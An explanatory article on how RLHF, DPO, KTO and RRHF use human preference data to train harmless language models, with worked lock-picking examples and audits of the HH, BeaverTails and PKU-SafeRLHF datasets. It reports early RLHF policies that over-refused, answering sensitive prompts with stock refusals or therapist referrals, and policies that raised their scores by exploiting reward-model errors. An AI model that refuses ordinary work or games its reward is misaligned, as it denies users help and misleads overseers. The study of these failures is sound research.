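# How RLHF, DPO, KTO and RRHF use human preference data to make language models harmless

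## Language models, preference pairs and harmlessness

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), direct preference optimisation (DPO), Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) and RRHF ("Rank Responses to align Human Feedback") train a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers apply them after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and, usually, to answer questions by imitating examples. One of their main uses is to make a model harmless. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, defines a harmless model as one that does not cause "physical, psychological, or social harm to people or the environment". In practice, "harmless" means more narrowly that the model does not help with harmful aims or produce toxic or dangerous content. The people who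 label its responses decide what counts as either, based on the instructions they are given.

Training a language model only to predict text does not make it harmless. A model trained on a corpus that includes lock-picking guides, for example, can write one. As Ouyang and colleagues point out, predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

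### The probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and these probabilities sum to one. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

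P(y | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

*N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), calculates the probability of "I want English food" using a model of restaurant queries that predicts each word from only the one before it. A sentence begins with "I" with probability 0.25, "want" follows "I" with probability 0.33, "English" follows "want" with probability 0.0011, "food" follows "English" with probability 0.5, and the sentence ends after "food" with probability 0.68. The product is 0.000031, which is small mainly because "English" rarely follows "want". A large language model's probabilities are multiplied in the same way, but each token's probability depends on everything before it. If one samples from the model many times, the product for a response is the share of samples expected to match it exactly.

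Products like this shrink quickly as responses get longer. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which is so small that a computer would round it to zero in a standard 32-bit number. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms (natural ones here), which turn the product into a sum. The log probability of the 200-token response is −138.6, and that of "I want English food" is −10.4. Logarithms also turn ratios into differences, so if training doubles a response's probability, its log probability rises by 0.69, however small the original probability was. Length still matters because every token adds a term that is zero or negative. A long response therefore tends to have a lower log probability than a short one, and a two-word refusal tends to start with a higher log probability than a refusal that gives reasons.

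### A prompt with three possible responses

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a function that maps each situation to a probability distribution over actions (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For a language model, the situation is the prompt x and the action is the whole response y. The policy, written π(y | x), is thus the language model in training, viewed as a distribution over responses.

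A real policy spreads its probability over more responses than anyone could list, so a toy case helps. A user asks how to pick a neighbour's lock, and only three responses are possible:

- R refuses, explains why and offers a lawful alternative.
- S refuses curtly.
- H gives the instructions.

Before preference training starts, the developers freeze a copy of the model, called the reference model, and measure all later change against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard recipe, in which the reference model is the model that has just been trained to imitate good examples. Suppose the reference model gives R a probability of 0.2, S 0.3 and H 0.5, so that it refuses half the time and helps the would-be burglar the other half.

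The usual measure of how far the policy has moved is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) × log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The sum runs over all responses and equals the average log ratio between the two models' probabilities, weighted by how often the policy now produces each response. At the start it is zero. If training moves the policy to 0.6 for R, 0.3 for S and 0.1 for H, then R contributes 0.6 × log 3 = 0.66, S contributes nothing and H contributes 0.1 × log 0.2 = −0.16, for a total of 0.50. Removing H while keeping R and S in their old proportion (0.4 and 0.6) gives a divergence of 0.69. Putting all the probability on R gives 1.61. A penalty on KL divergence is therefore much smaller when the policy only drops the harmful response than when it always gives the best one. Rafailov and colleagues write that such a penalty keeps the policy near the kind of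 text on which the learned scores are accurate and preserves variety in the model's responses.

### What supervised fine-tuning does with bad examples

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to teach a model good responses. It trains the model on example prompts and responses, raising each response's log probability token by token. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) tracked a model's confidence on 500 programming examples and found that SFT raised it for the preferred response throughout training. SFT does not use the dispreferred response to the same prompt.

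Suppose SFT on R raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.6, and the probabilities of the other two fall proportionally, S to 0.15 and H to 0.25. H became less likely only because probabilities must sum to one. It is still more likely than S, because the training data contained no evidence that a curt refusal is better than a set of instructions.

In a real model, the probability of H may not even fall, because the probability that R gains can come from any other response. *ORPO* (2024) offers some evidence. The method adds to SFT a term that favours the preferred response over the dispreferred one, and the experiments varied the weight on that term. At a weight of 0.1, close to plain SFT, the log probabilities of dispreferred responses did not fall and stayed near those of preferred responses. A plausible reason is that two answers to one prompt share much of their vocabulary and subject matter,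 so training on one also raises the probability of the other. At a weight of 0.5, the log probabilities of preferred responses rose and those of dispreferred responses fell.

Training on H with SFT would make matters worse, since SFT raises the probability of whatever text it is given. Adding a warning label does not fix this. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) examined training text that presents insecure code under a heading such as "DO NOT USE". The model learned that insecure code follows such a heading, and it produced the code. The paper recommends counting examples of what not to do as positive examples, because they have the same effect in training.

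Developers can work around the problem. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) lists several methods from work on reasoning, such as having a stronger model rewrite a bad answer into a good one, or adding a prefix that marks the answer as bad. Conditional SFT also marks answers. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, describe it as putting a control token before each training response and then, in use, supplying the token for desirable responses. In their comparison, DPO matched or outperformed conditional SFT at every model size, though the gap was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters up. Conditional SFT has a further drawback for harmlessness, because the model still learns to write H after a different token.

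RLHF and its relatives use bad examples more directly than SFT does. Lambert describes their losses as contrastive, meaning that training computes them by comparing responses, so a bad response provides its own training signal. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that, during a critical phase of training, one more negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as one more positive example. That figure does not carry over to harmlessness, but it suggests how much training signal SFT leaves unused.

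### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Contrastive training usually uses preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked preferred and the other dispreferred. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes harmlessness data in this form. Crowdworkers wrote red-team prompts, which are meant to draw a harmful response from a model, then marked the more harmless of two model-generated responses. The lock question would serve as such a prompt, and its three responses make three pairs: R with S, S with H, and R with H.

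People disagree with one another and are not always consistent themselves, so a single mark is a noisy record. The Bradley-Terry model is a common way to describe the noise. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r, a number for how much people favour it, and that the chance of preferring one response depends on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

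Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones.

If the rewards in the lock example are 2 for R, 1 for S and −1 for H, the model predicts that R beats S 73% of the time (a difference of 1), S beats H 88% of the time (a difference of 2) and R beats H 95% of the time (a difference of 3). Even when comparing R with H, annotators would prefer the lock-picking instructions about 5% of the time. A large preference dataset will contain some pairs like this, and training will use them too.

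The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so rewards of 102, 101 and 99 would give the same three percentages. The rewards of 1 for S and −1 for H therefore do not show that S is safe or that H is harmful. Three dangerous responses to another prompt could have the same rewards as R, S and H.

Reward differences in the model also add up, so if R leads S by 1 and S leads H by 2, R must lead H by 3. Human judgments may not fit this pattern. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference methods, note that preferences can run in a circle when different qualities decide different comparisons. Labellers might choose R over S for its courtesy, S over H for its safety, and H over R because it answers the question, and no set of rewards can reproduce those choices. The model also doesn't distinguish doubt from disagreement. The 73% for R over S could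 come from labellers who are each unsure, or from a group in which 73% always choose R and 27% always choose S. Lambert considers the formula a useful approximation that often works well, but the methods that rely on it share its limitations.

### Four ways to use the judgments

RLHF trains a separate reward model on preference pairs, then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) introduced the method, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) applied it to harmlessness. DPO (Rafailov et al., 2023) trains the policy directly on the pairs without a separate reward model, using the change in a response's probability since the start of training in place of a reward. KTO (Ethayarajh et al., 2024) needs no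 pairs. It takes single responses labelled desirable or undesirable and moves them above or below a reference point. RRHF (Yuan, Yuan et al., 2023) takes several responses to one prompt, ranked by people or a reward model, and trains the policy to put their length-adjusted log probabilities in the same order.

RLHF, DPO, KTO and RRHF all aim to raise the probability of preferred responses, but they do not always succeed. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, report that DPO often struggles to raise the probability of the preferred response and lower that of the dispreferred one. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that both can become less likely because the loss constrains only the gap between them. The four methods differ in what they compare and in which baseline and whose samples they use.

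| Method | What it compares | Baseline | Whose samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Scores from a learned reward model | The reference model, through a KL penalty | The current policy's own |
| DPO | Two responses to one prompt | The reference model's probability for each response | A fixed set from before training |
| KTO | One response with a reference point | The reference model, and the policy's KL divergence from it | A fixed set from before training |
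| RRHF | Several responses to one prompt, in order | None | Any source, including other models and people; usually from before training |

The choice of baseline matters even in the lock example. Under RRHF, the test is whether R is now more probable than H, after adjusting for length. Under DPO, the test is whether R's probability relative to H has risen since training began, which can be true even if H is still more probable.

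The source of the samples also matters. Online training uses responses sampled from the current policy, while offline training uses a fixed set. If every pair for the lock question compares R with S, offline DPO never trains on H and changes H's probability only as a side effect. Online RLHF samples H about half the time at first, so its reward model has to score H. If the reward model was trained on the same pairs, it has to extrapolate from other prompts, because none of those pairs include H.

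## What a harmlessness label records

RLHF, DPO, KTO and RRHF all start from people's judgments of responses. Developers can ask people which of two responses is less harmful, whether a single response is safe, or which of two responses is better overall. The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others, so two datasets that are both treated as harmlessness data can teach a model different things.

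### Three questions about a response

Let V be another response to the lock-picking prompt, a vague answer that names the tools but does not explain how to use them. V is harmful, but less harmful than H, which gives full instructions.

| Pair | Less harmful? | Safe? | Better overall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (refusal with reasons) and S (curt refusal) | No clear answer | Both | R |
| R and H (full instructions) | R | Only R | R for most people; H for someone who cares only about getting an answer |
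| V (vague instructions) and H | V | Neither | H for someone who values thoroughness |

Responses V and H are both harmful. A labeller who judged each one alone would mark both as unsafe, but comparing them still makes one the preferred response. A training method that uses only the preference mark treats V exactly as it would treat R. It makes the opposite mistake with R and S, because both are safe, including the one that loses the comparison.

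If one response is safe and the other is not, the safe one is less harmful. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of answers to red-team prompts, enforces this by always ranking a safe response above an unsafe one, but this rule cannot help with V and H.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) prints a real pair of this kind. The prompt asks how to hack into a government database and steal classified information. Both responses recommend emails that pose as messages from someone the victim trusts. The longer one also describes how the attacker gains control of the system and avoids leaving traces, while the shorter one briefly lists some further approaches. The labellers marked both as unsafe, at the highest severity level. They judged the longer response more helpful and the shorter one less harmful. A dataset that kept only the harmlessness comparison would present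 the shorter set of hacking advice as the preferred response.

Whether a response is better overall also depends on qualities other than harmlessness. *BeaverTails* gives the example of a detailed, accurate answer to a question about making methamphetamine, which is both helpful and extremely harmful. In less extreme cases, people may choose on grounds other than safety. For *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 blind comparisons of medical answers from at least 736 clinicians, who also rated the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. In a substantial share of the votes, the chosen answer was no safer than the rejected one by the clinician's own ratings. Length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than the safety ratings did.

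Small effects like this can add up to a misleading ranking. GPT-OSS 120B, the model that clinicians preferred most, also failed the largest share of its harmlessness ratings, 18.0%. Llama 3.3 70B failed 6.8% but came second from last in preference. The models did not all answer the same questions, so this comparison is less reliable evidence than the votes on individual pairs.

### How crowdworkers made the HH data

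Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, which Bai and colleagues collected for their 2022 paper, uses separate tasks for helpfulness and harmlessness. In both, crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two responses at each turn. For helpfulness, they asked for assistance and chose the more helpful and honest response. For harmlessness, they wrote red-team prompts, such as requests for help planning a bank robbery or attempts to provoke toxic language. They then chose the *more harmful* response, whereas the crowdworkers described in *Constitutional AI* chose the more harmless one.

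Developers reverse this choice for training, so that the response the worker did not choose becomes the preferred one. The reversal loses no information about a single pair, because marking H as more harmful than R is equivalent to marking R as less harmful than H. But the choice also affected later pairs, because the conversation continued from the chosen response. A worker who chose H wrote the next message to a model that had just explained how to pick a lock. Harmlessness conversations therefore tended to get worse as they went on, and later pairs often followed harmful text. Bai and colleagues wanted this because it let workers fully explore the models' weaknesses.

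The base set contains 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, with about four from a typical conversation. Two later rounds used better models. One added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 harmlessness comparisons, and the other added 22,000, all for helpfulness. Almost all the harmlessness data therefore come from the project's earliest model, before any RLHF. That model probably produced few good refusals, so workers rarely had two of them to compare.

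Workers could also say how strongly they preferred a response. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, so the data contain no ties. A choice between a mild insult and bomb-making instructions counts as much as a choice between two similar insults, as long as the worker felt more than the weakest preference. The rule probably also removed many pairs like R and S, because a worker who had to name the more harmful of two refusals would often have seen little difference and picked the weakest option.

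Bai and colleagues write that their own dataset "does not provide guidance on the upper end of the distribution" and only teaches models what not to do. They would have liked to teach models to explain why a request is harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it, which they call "hostage negotiation". After the first turn of a conversation, their models had no examples of such a response to learn from. A model can do well on these data by answering "I can't answer that", which contributed to the over-refusal in their early RLHF models.

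They recommend that others ask workers to choose the best response instead. But in early trials, some workers found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour while picking the least harmful response, and made errors.

The paper does not define harm, and the researchers mostly let workers use their own intuitions. The researchers recruited these workers in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and later through Upwork. When they first reviewed the workforce, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers evaluated these people mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, expecting that those who wrote well would also judge well.

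The results only partly met that expectation. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of roughly 320 test comparisons, which Bai and colleagues call poor. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. The comparisons were a sample from the combined helpfulness and harmlessness test set, so the figure does not show whether the two groups disagreed more about harm or about helpfulness.

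### What audits of the HH data found

HH is still in wide use. In March 2026, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) called it a standard benchmark for alignment research. The most detailed audit of its contents comes from Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. They took a random tenth of the harmlessness data, about 4,200 conversations, and judged each preferred response on its own:

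- 11.8% were acceptable. The model refused for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful and gave advice.
- 44.5% were unhelpful. They were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or printing a row of symbols.
- 43.7% were harmful, and crowdworkers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse.

If the crowdworkers ordered the pairs in the last group correctly, both responses in those pairs were harmful, and such pairs would make up more than two-fifths of the harmlessness data. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice", because the workers had no good answer to pick. The exact shares are uncertain, since Chehbouni and colleagues labelled the conversations themselves, with only one person labelling each. But the acceptable group is so small that moderate errors would not change the overall pattern, which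 fits the criticism Bai and colleagues made two years earlier.

The prompts also vary in severity. Some workers asked about violent crimes, while others asked what a person eating alphabet soup would write. HH has no severity labels, so training gives both kinds of prompt the same weight. Chehbouni and colleagues also found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness prompts than in the helpfulness ones, so a model could learn to associate the words themselves with harm.

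*SEAL* (2024), an automated audit of the whole dataset, reports a much lower rate of harmful responses. It classed 94.2% of preferred responses and 89.5% of dispreferred responses as harmless. Most of the difference arises because *SEAL* also covers the helpfulness data, which is about 73% of HH. If 43.7% of the preferred responses in the remaining 27% are harmful, those harmful responses make up about 12% of all preferred responses. That is still twice the 5.8% that *SEAL* found, so its classifier was probably more lenient than the human auditors.

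Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, had GPT-4o-mini judge 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH, and it rated 87.2% of the dispreferred responses safe. HH contains only about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, so the sample must include helpfulness pairs, in which a safe response can lose for being wrong or incomplete. The result therefore does not mean that crowdworkers got the labels backwards, but a developer who treats every dispreferred response in HH as unsafe will train the model against a large number of safe ones.

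### BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF

BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, both from teams led by Peking University researchers, record judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In BeaverTails, labellers first decide whether a question and its answer, taken together, pose a risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation or self-harm. They label the pair "safe" only if it poses no risk in any category. They then rank the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The larger BeaverTails release contains 333,963 safety judgments on 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, and 361,903 comparisons for each of the two rankings.

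Judging the question and answer together means that a refusal of a harmful request counts as safe. *CourtGuard* (2026) points out that many datasets built for content moderation also count the intent behind the prompt, so some BeaverTails labels change when a different policy is applied to the same text. A safety label always depends on such a policy, even if the dataset's users never read it.

Several people labelled most items in BeaverTails. They agreed 81.68% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 60.91% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful. Random choices would produce about 50% agreement on either question. The ranking rule fixes the order when one answer is safe and the other is not, so most of the disagreement probably concerns pairs in which both answers are safe or both are harmful. Labellers can often tell that two answers are both unsafe, but disagree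 about which is worse when the difference is smaller than it is between V and H.

PKU-SafeRLHF (2025) is a later and more elaborate dataset. It has 44,600 prompts, most of them written by language models, and 265,000 question-answer pairs with safety labels. There are 19 harm categories and three severity levels:

- Minor harm has a slight or limited effect, breaks no law, and needs only simple personal measures.
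- Moderate harm may seriously injure or even kill individuals, and calls for government or professional intervention.
- Severe harm affects whole groups, and calls for national or international resources.

Some of the dataset's 166,800 preference records give separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the others give a single preference that weighs the two together. Under the labelling guide, annotators choose the safer response even when both have the same severity, unless the two are highly similar. The dataset therefore deliberately includes pairs in which both responses are harmful, as HH does, but its safety labels let a developer find them. SafeDPO, a variant of DPO that *Suan* (2026) describes, uses such labels to discard these pairs before training.

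Developers who ignore PKU-SafeRLHF's safety labels can have the same problem as with HH. Kumar and colleagues applied their GPT-4o-mini judge to 43,452 pairs from the dataset and classed 82.2% of the preferred responses as unsafe. This seems inconsistent with the dataset's own labels, which mark only about half of all responses as unsafe. A stricter judge or an unusual selection of pairs could explain the difference. Even if the figure were much lower, many preferred responses would still be ones that developers would not want a model to imitate. Kumar and colleagues kept only the pairs in which their judge found the preferred response safe and the dispreferred one unsafe.

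### Whose judgments, and how steady they are

HH left harm undefined, while PKU-SafeRLHF's 28 annotators worked from a long guide. A guide makes labels more consistent, but the labels also come to reflect the views of the people who wrote it. This one counts political and emotional harm as unsafe content, and one of its examples of an unsafe response is a list of swear words that the user asked for. In another example, a user wants to protest against the government. One response plans an armed overthrow, and the other suggests organising demonstrations with the help of fake accounts and misleading posts. The guide ranks the second response as safer but still moderately harmful.

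Many people would accept that ranking, but the guide's treatment of political speech is more contestable. Under "endangering national security", it lists private discussion of "reactionary topics" as a minor harm, and expressing the view that a government should be overthrown, without acting on it, as a moderate one. Labellers in another country, or with no guide, could well call the same responses safe.

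The same person may also give different answers on different occasions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied people who rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to the same request worded differently. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

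Ghafouri and colleagues found that such errors lean in one direction, so they are less likely than random errors to cancel out over many labels. The less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores may come from the scale, since a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The study also used ratings of single prompts, and people may be more consistent when they compare two responses side by side. Still, these results give a reason to doubt that more labels from the same people would remove the problem.

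In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) sorted 512 HH pairs by the gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses, then had GPT-4 relabel each pair 12 times. In the fifth with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times for more than half of the pairs and matched the original human label 83% of the time. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, it gave a unanimous answer for fewer than 40% of pairs, split between 6–6 and 9–3 on nearly 40%, and matched the human label less than half the time.

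Judged against GPT-4's choices, a single label on a close pair is thus not much better than chance, and there is usually only one label per pair. Lin and colleagues calculate that when opinion on a pair is fairly evenly divided, it would take between 28 and 97 labels to estimate, within 10 percentage points, how often people would prefer one response, depending on the split and the confidence required. Nobody collects that many for a dataset the size of HH. Lin and colleagues propose training only on pairs with large gaps, which makes the labels cleaner but removes some of the harder cases.

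Using AI to write the labels is a cheaper way to address inconsistency, and PKU-SafeRLHF does this in part. GPT-4 first labelled each item and gave its reasoning, and human annotators then revised the result. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers 86.2% of the time, slightly more often than the crowdworkers did (83.8%). GPT-4 and the crowdworkers agreed with each other 82.3% of the time.

But the crowdworkers had seen GPT-4's label and reasoning before they gave their own, so the 82.3% is weak evidence that they would have reached the same judgment independently. GPT-4 also did the first quality check. It reviewed a fifth of each batch of labels, and annotators had to redo any batch in which fewer than 80% of the reviewed labels passed. Human inspectors and researchers sampled the data afterwards, but an annotator who often disagreed with GPT-4 would still have had more work sent back. Some of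 what PKU-SafeRLHF records as human preference is therefore GPT-4's judgment, and the agreement figures don't measure how much.

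## RLHF: a learned score for harmlessness

A dataset like HH covers only the prompts and responses that people judged, and a deployed model will handle many others. RLHF uses a reward model, which Anthropic's papers call a preference model, to extend those judgments to new text. It trains only the reward model on the human preference pairs. It then trains the policy on the reward model's scores, so an error in the scores can become an error in the policy's behaviour.

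### Fitting the reward model

A reward model usually starts as a copy of the model that SFT produced. Rafailov and colleagues describe adding a final layer that outputs one number, so that the network reads a prompt and a response and returns a score r(x, y). For each preference pair, with y_w preferred and y_l dispreferred, training lowers this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley-Terry probability of the labeller's choice, so the loss is small when the reward model gives that choice a high probability. If the reward model gives R (the refusal with reasons) and H (the lock-picking instructions) the same score, the loss is 0.69. If it scores R higher by 3, the loss is 0.05 for a labeller who chose R and 3.05 for one who chose H. When 95% of labellers choose R, the average loss is lowest if R scores about 2.9 higher than H, because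 the predicted probability of choosing R is then also 95%. The gap between the scores therefore reflects how reliably people choose one response over the other, not how much damage the worse one could do.

Bai and colleagues trained reward models in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained them first on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then on the human feedback, using each set only once to limit overfitting. To test the scores outside their own data, they used Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a set of conversations in which each chatbot reply is labeled harmful or not harmful. The harmful replies had significantly lower scores, although they probably differed a good deal from the reward models' training text. This is direct evidence that a judgment of harm can transfer to new text, at least on average.

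### Sampling, scoring and updating

The next stage needs prompts but no further labels. Bai and colleagues took 137,000 prompts from their comparison data, without the responses, and had a language model write another 369,000. Nobody had compared responses to these generated prompts, which made up nearly three-quarters of the total. Even for the prompts from the comparison data, the policy wrote new responses that no crowdworker had seen.

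Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy generates a response to a prompt.
2. The reward model scores the response.
3. The training program subtracts a penalty if the policy now favours that response more than the reference model did.
4. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy.

Steps 2 and 3 give each sampled response a total reward:

total reward = r(x, y) − β × log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

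The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty, averaged over the policy's own responses, equals β times the KL divergence from the reference model.

PPO first subtracts from the total reward the average reward that the policy would earn for that prompt, which another network usually estimates. The difference is the *advantage*. PPO makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the lock example, the policy equals the reference model at the start of training, so the penalty is zero. The scores are 2 for R, 1 for S (the curt refusal) and −1 for H, and their probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the average reward is 0.2. The advantages are therefore 1.8 for R, 0.8 for S and −1.2 for H. Early in training, PPO makes the curt refusal more likely as well as the good one, because both have rewards above the average.

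The advantages come from a limited sample and hold only for the policy that produced it, so a large step could do damage. PPO discourages large steps by *clipping*. Let ρ be the response's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it, and let A be the advantage. PPO maximises the smaller of two quantities:

min [ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A]

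The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of the range. Bai and colleagues set ε to 0.2. Once R's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.24, raising it further does not improve the objective, and neither does lowering H's probability further once it has fallen from 0.50 to 0.40. Larger changes are still possible, but further improvement requires generating new responses from the policy and computing their advantages. Most implementations clip the ratio for each token, not for the whole response. Clipping matters most when developers use each sample several times, as Bai and colleagues did in some runs. They found that more reuse typically made training more stable.

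Nothing in this procedure checks whether the scores are right. Bai and colleagues recall an earlier project in which researchers trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on human preferences. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write fluent text with the most negative sentiment it could. A developer could reverse a harmlessness score in the same way, by accident or on purpose.

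### The policy that training aims for

PPO is a way of searching for the policy with the highest average total reward. For a given reward model, that policy has an exact formula, which Rafailov and colleagues give as the starting point for DPO:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. A real language model has too many possible responses for anyone to compute Z(x), but with three responses it is easy. When β is 1, the products are 0.2 × e² = 1.48 for R, 0.3 × e = 0.82 for S and 0.5 × e⁻¹ = 0.18 for H. They sum to 2.48, so the optimal policy gives R a probability of 0.60, S 0.33 and H 0.07.

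| β | R | S | H | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.005 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.01 |

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, so it also preserves more of that model's tendency to help burglars. At a β of 10, the policy still gives the instructions 44% of the time, even though the reward model ranks the three responses correctly.

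The formula also gives the policy that PPO would converge to. With β at 1, R's total reward under that policy is its score of 2 minus a penalty of 1.09, and S's is its score of 1 minus a penalty of 0.09. H is rarer than under the reference model, so its penalty is negative and adds 1.91 to its score of −1. All three totals equal 0.91, so every advantage is zero and PPO stops changing the policy.

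H keeps some probability at any β above zero because a finite score can't reduce a probability to zero. The formula, like the Bradley-Terry model, depends only on the differences between scores, so RLHF would favour the least bad of three dangerous responses in the same way.

Bai and colleagues write that there is "no good reason" to use the reward model's score directly as the reward, and that it may be better to penalise bad behaviour more heavily to improve a model's worst outputs. They did not test this idea. If H's reward were −5 instead of −1, the optimal policy at a β of 1 would produce H 0.15% of the time instead of 7%. But the −5 could not be learned from the preference pairs, because a gap of 7 between R and H implies that people choose R more than 99.9% of the time, and in the example they choose it 95% of the time. Someone would have to set the extra penalty by deciding how bad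 H is.

Their β was 0.001. The KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty lowered the reward by less than 0.1. A gap of 0.1 between two responses means that people would choose the higher-scoring one about 52.5% of the time. They suspected that the penalty was unnecessary. With a β that small, the formula would put practically all the probability in the lock example on R, so the limited amount of training probably did more than the penalty to keep their policies from such extremes. For much of training, the score rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the improvement in score took about four times as much divergence.

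### Over-optimising for harmlessness

Earlier in the project, many of Bai and colleagues' policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. They advised users to see a therapist or seek professional help whenever users expressed any displeasure. To find out why, the researchers compared a policy's scores with those of the responses in the human data, separately for harmlessness and helpfulness prompts. The policy scored near the top of the data's range on harmlessness prompts but well within it on helpfulness prompts, where its scores probably had room to rise. They concluded that training had gone too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness.

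They attribute the imbalance to how easy it is to refuse. The same stock refusal works for bank robbery, bomb-making and lock-picking, so an update that makes it more likely on one prompt probably helps on the others too, whereas learning to answer a question about tax law does little to improve an answer about bread. If a policy is unsure whether a prompt is harmful, refusing carries little penalty unless training includes enough prompts on which refusing scores badly.

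The shortage of thoughtful refusals in the HH data made things worse. In the lock example, suppose the reference model never produces R, and gives S a probability of 0.375 and H 0.625. With the same scores and a β of 1, the optimal policy refuses curtly 82% of the time. PPO can only reinforce responses that the policy generates, so the high score for R has no effect if R never appears. The reward model may also not give R a high score if its training data contained few responses of that kind.

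Bai and colleagues say they partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. For a later model, they measured how often the policy gave the better response in a held-out pair a higher average log probability per token than the worse one. This figure did not seem to improve on harmlessness pairs during training, and they suspected that the large share of helpfulness prompts was the reason. Crowdworkers still judged the final models much less harmful than models trained only to be helpful. But the balance between caution and helpfulness depended on the mixture of prompts, which the researchers chose and crowdworkers had expressed no preference about.

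### Testing the score against a second reward model

A policy can also raise its score by exploiting errors in the reward model, without producing responses that people prefer. Asking people to compare successive versions of the policy would reveal this, but it is slow and expensive. Bai and colleagues devised a cheaper test. They split their combined helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. One model supplied the rewards for PPO, and the other was used only to score the results.

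The two scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model PPO was using scored the policy higher than the other one did, so some of the later improvement was specific to one half of the data. Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly on a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

The test cannot detect errors that both reward models share, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may exist. Both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers, who had the same instructions. If those workers preferred evasive answers when requests were harmful, both models would learn to favour evasion, and their scores would agree even if the policy came to refuse everything. Responses in these runs were also at most 32 tokens long, which leaves little room for errors that only appear in longer text.

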